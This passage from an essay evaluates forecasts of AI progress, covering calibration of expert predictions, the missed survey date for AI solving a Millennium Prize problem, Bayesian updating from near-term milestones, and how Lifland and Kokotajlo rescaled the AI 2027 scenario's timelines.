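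The last two rows show that some forecasts were not too slow. Epoch AI likewise found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

These results are far from independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Such forecasts will miss whichever trend continues, and they will all miss on the same side, so ten of these misses are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Todd reports that the outcomes of three of five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals. If those were 80 percent intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would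 do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. That median implies a 4 percent chance of a solution by then if the hazard is constant, and about 0.2 percent if it rises linearly. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, which results in a logarithmic score of 2.66.

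*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60 percent that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. As a yes-or-no forecast, this gets a respectable-looking logarithmic score of 0.51 if the outcome is yes. But if we assume a constant hazard, the same forecast gives only about a 6 percent chance of it happening in the first year. A distant deadline can therefore make a forecaster who was badly wrong about the date look fairly good.

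### From early misses to distant dates

A missed near-term forecast should change a distant forecast only to the extent that the same cause drives both. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives a milestone an 80 percent chance by 2040 if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow, or 50 percent overall. An easier milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving this year if progress is fast and 10 percent if it is slow. If it arrives, fast progress becomes six times as likely as slow, and the probability for 2040 rises to 71 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 38 percent. If the easier milestone were equally likely under fast and slow progress, its arrival would not change the 2040 forecast.

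Lifland and Kokotajlo make a stronger assumption when they grade the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they stretched its remaining dates to match. The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which originally spanned 2027, then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August they estimated the pace at 70–90 percent of the scenario's.

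Stretching the dates works if one general rate of progress governs every step, but not if a later step depends on something the early measures don't capture. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, but in mathematics the gap was small. That is a reason to expect smaller gaps elsewhere, but it is little evidence about robots that can wire a house, or about how long hospitals take to change their procedures. An error of 28 years about mathematics also doesn't justify moving every other date in the survey 28 years earlier.

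The later parts of the curves remain mostly untested. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th percentiles for an automated coder were five months apart, and their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. The arrival of an automated coder by the end of November 2027 would favour Kokotajlo's August curve over Lifland's by about three to one. If none had arrived by the end of April 2030, Lifland's would be favoured by about five to one. But both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't be evidence against either if governments or companies slow development.
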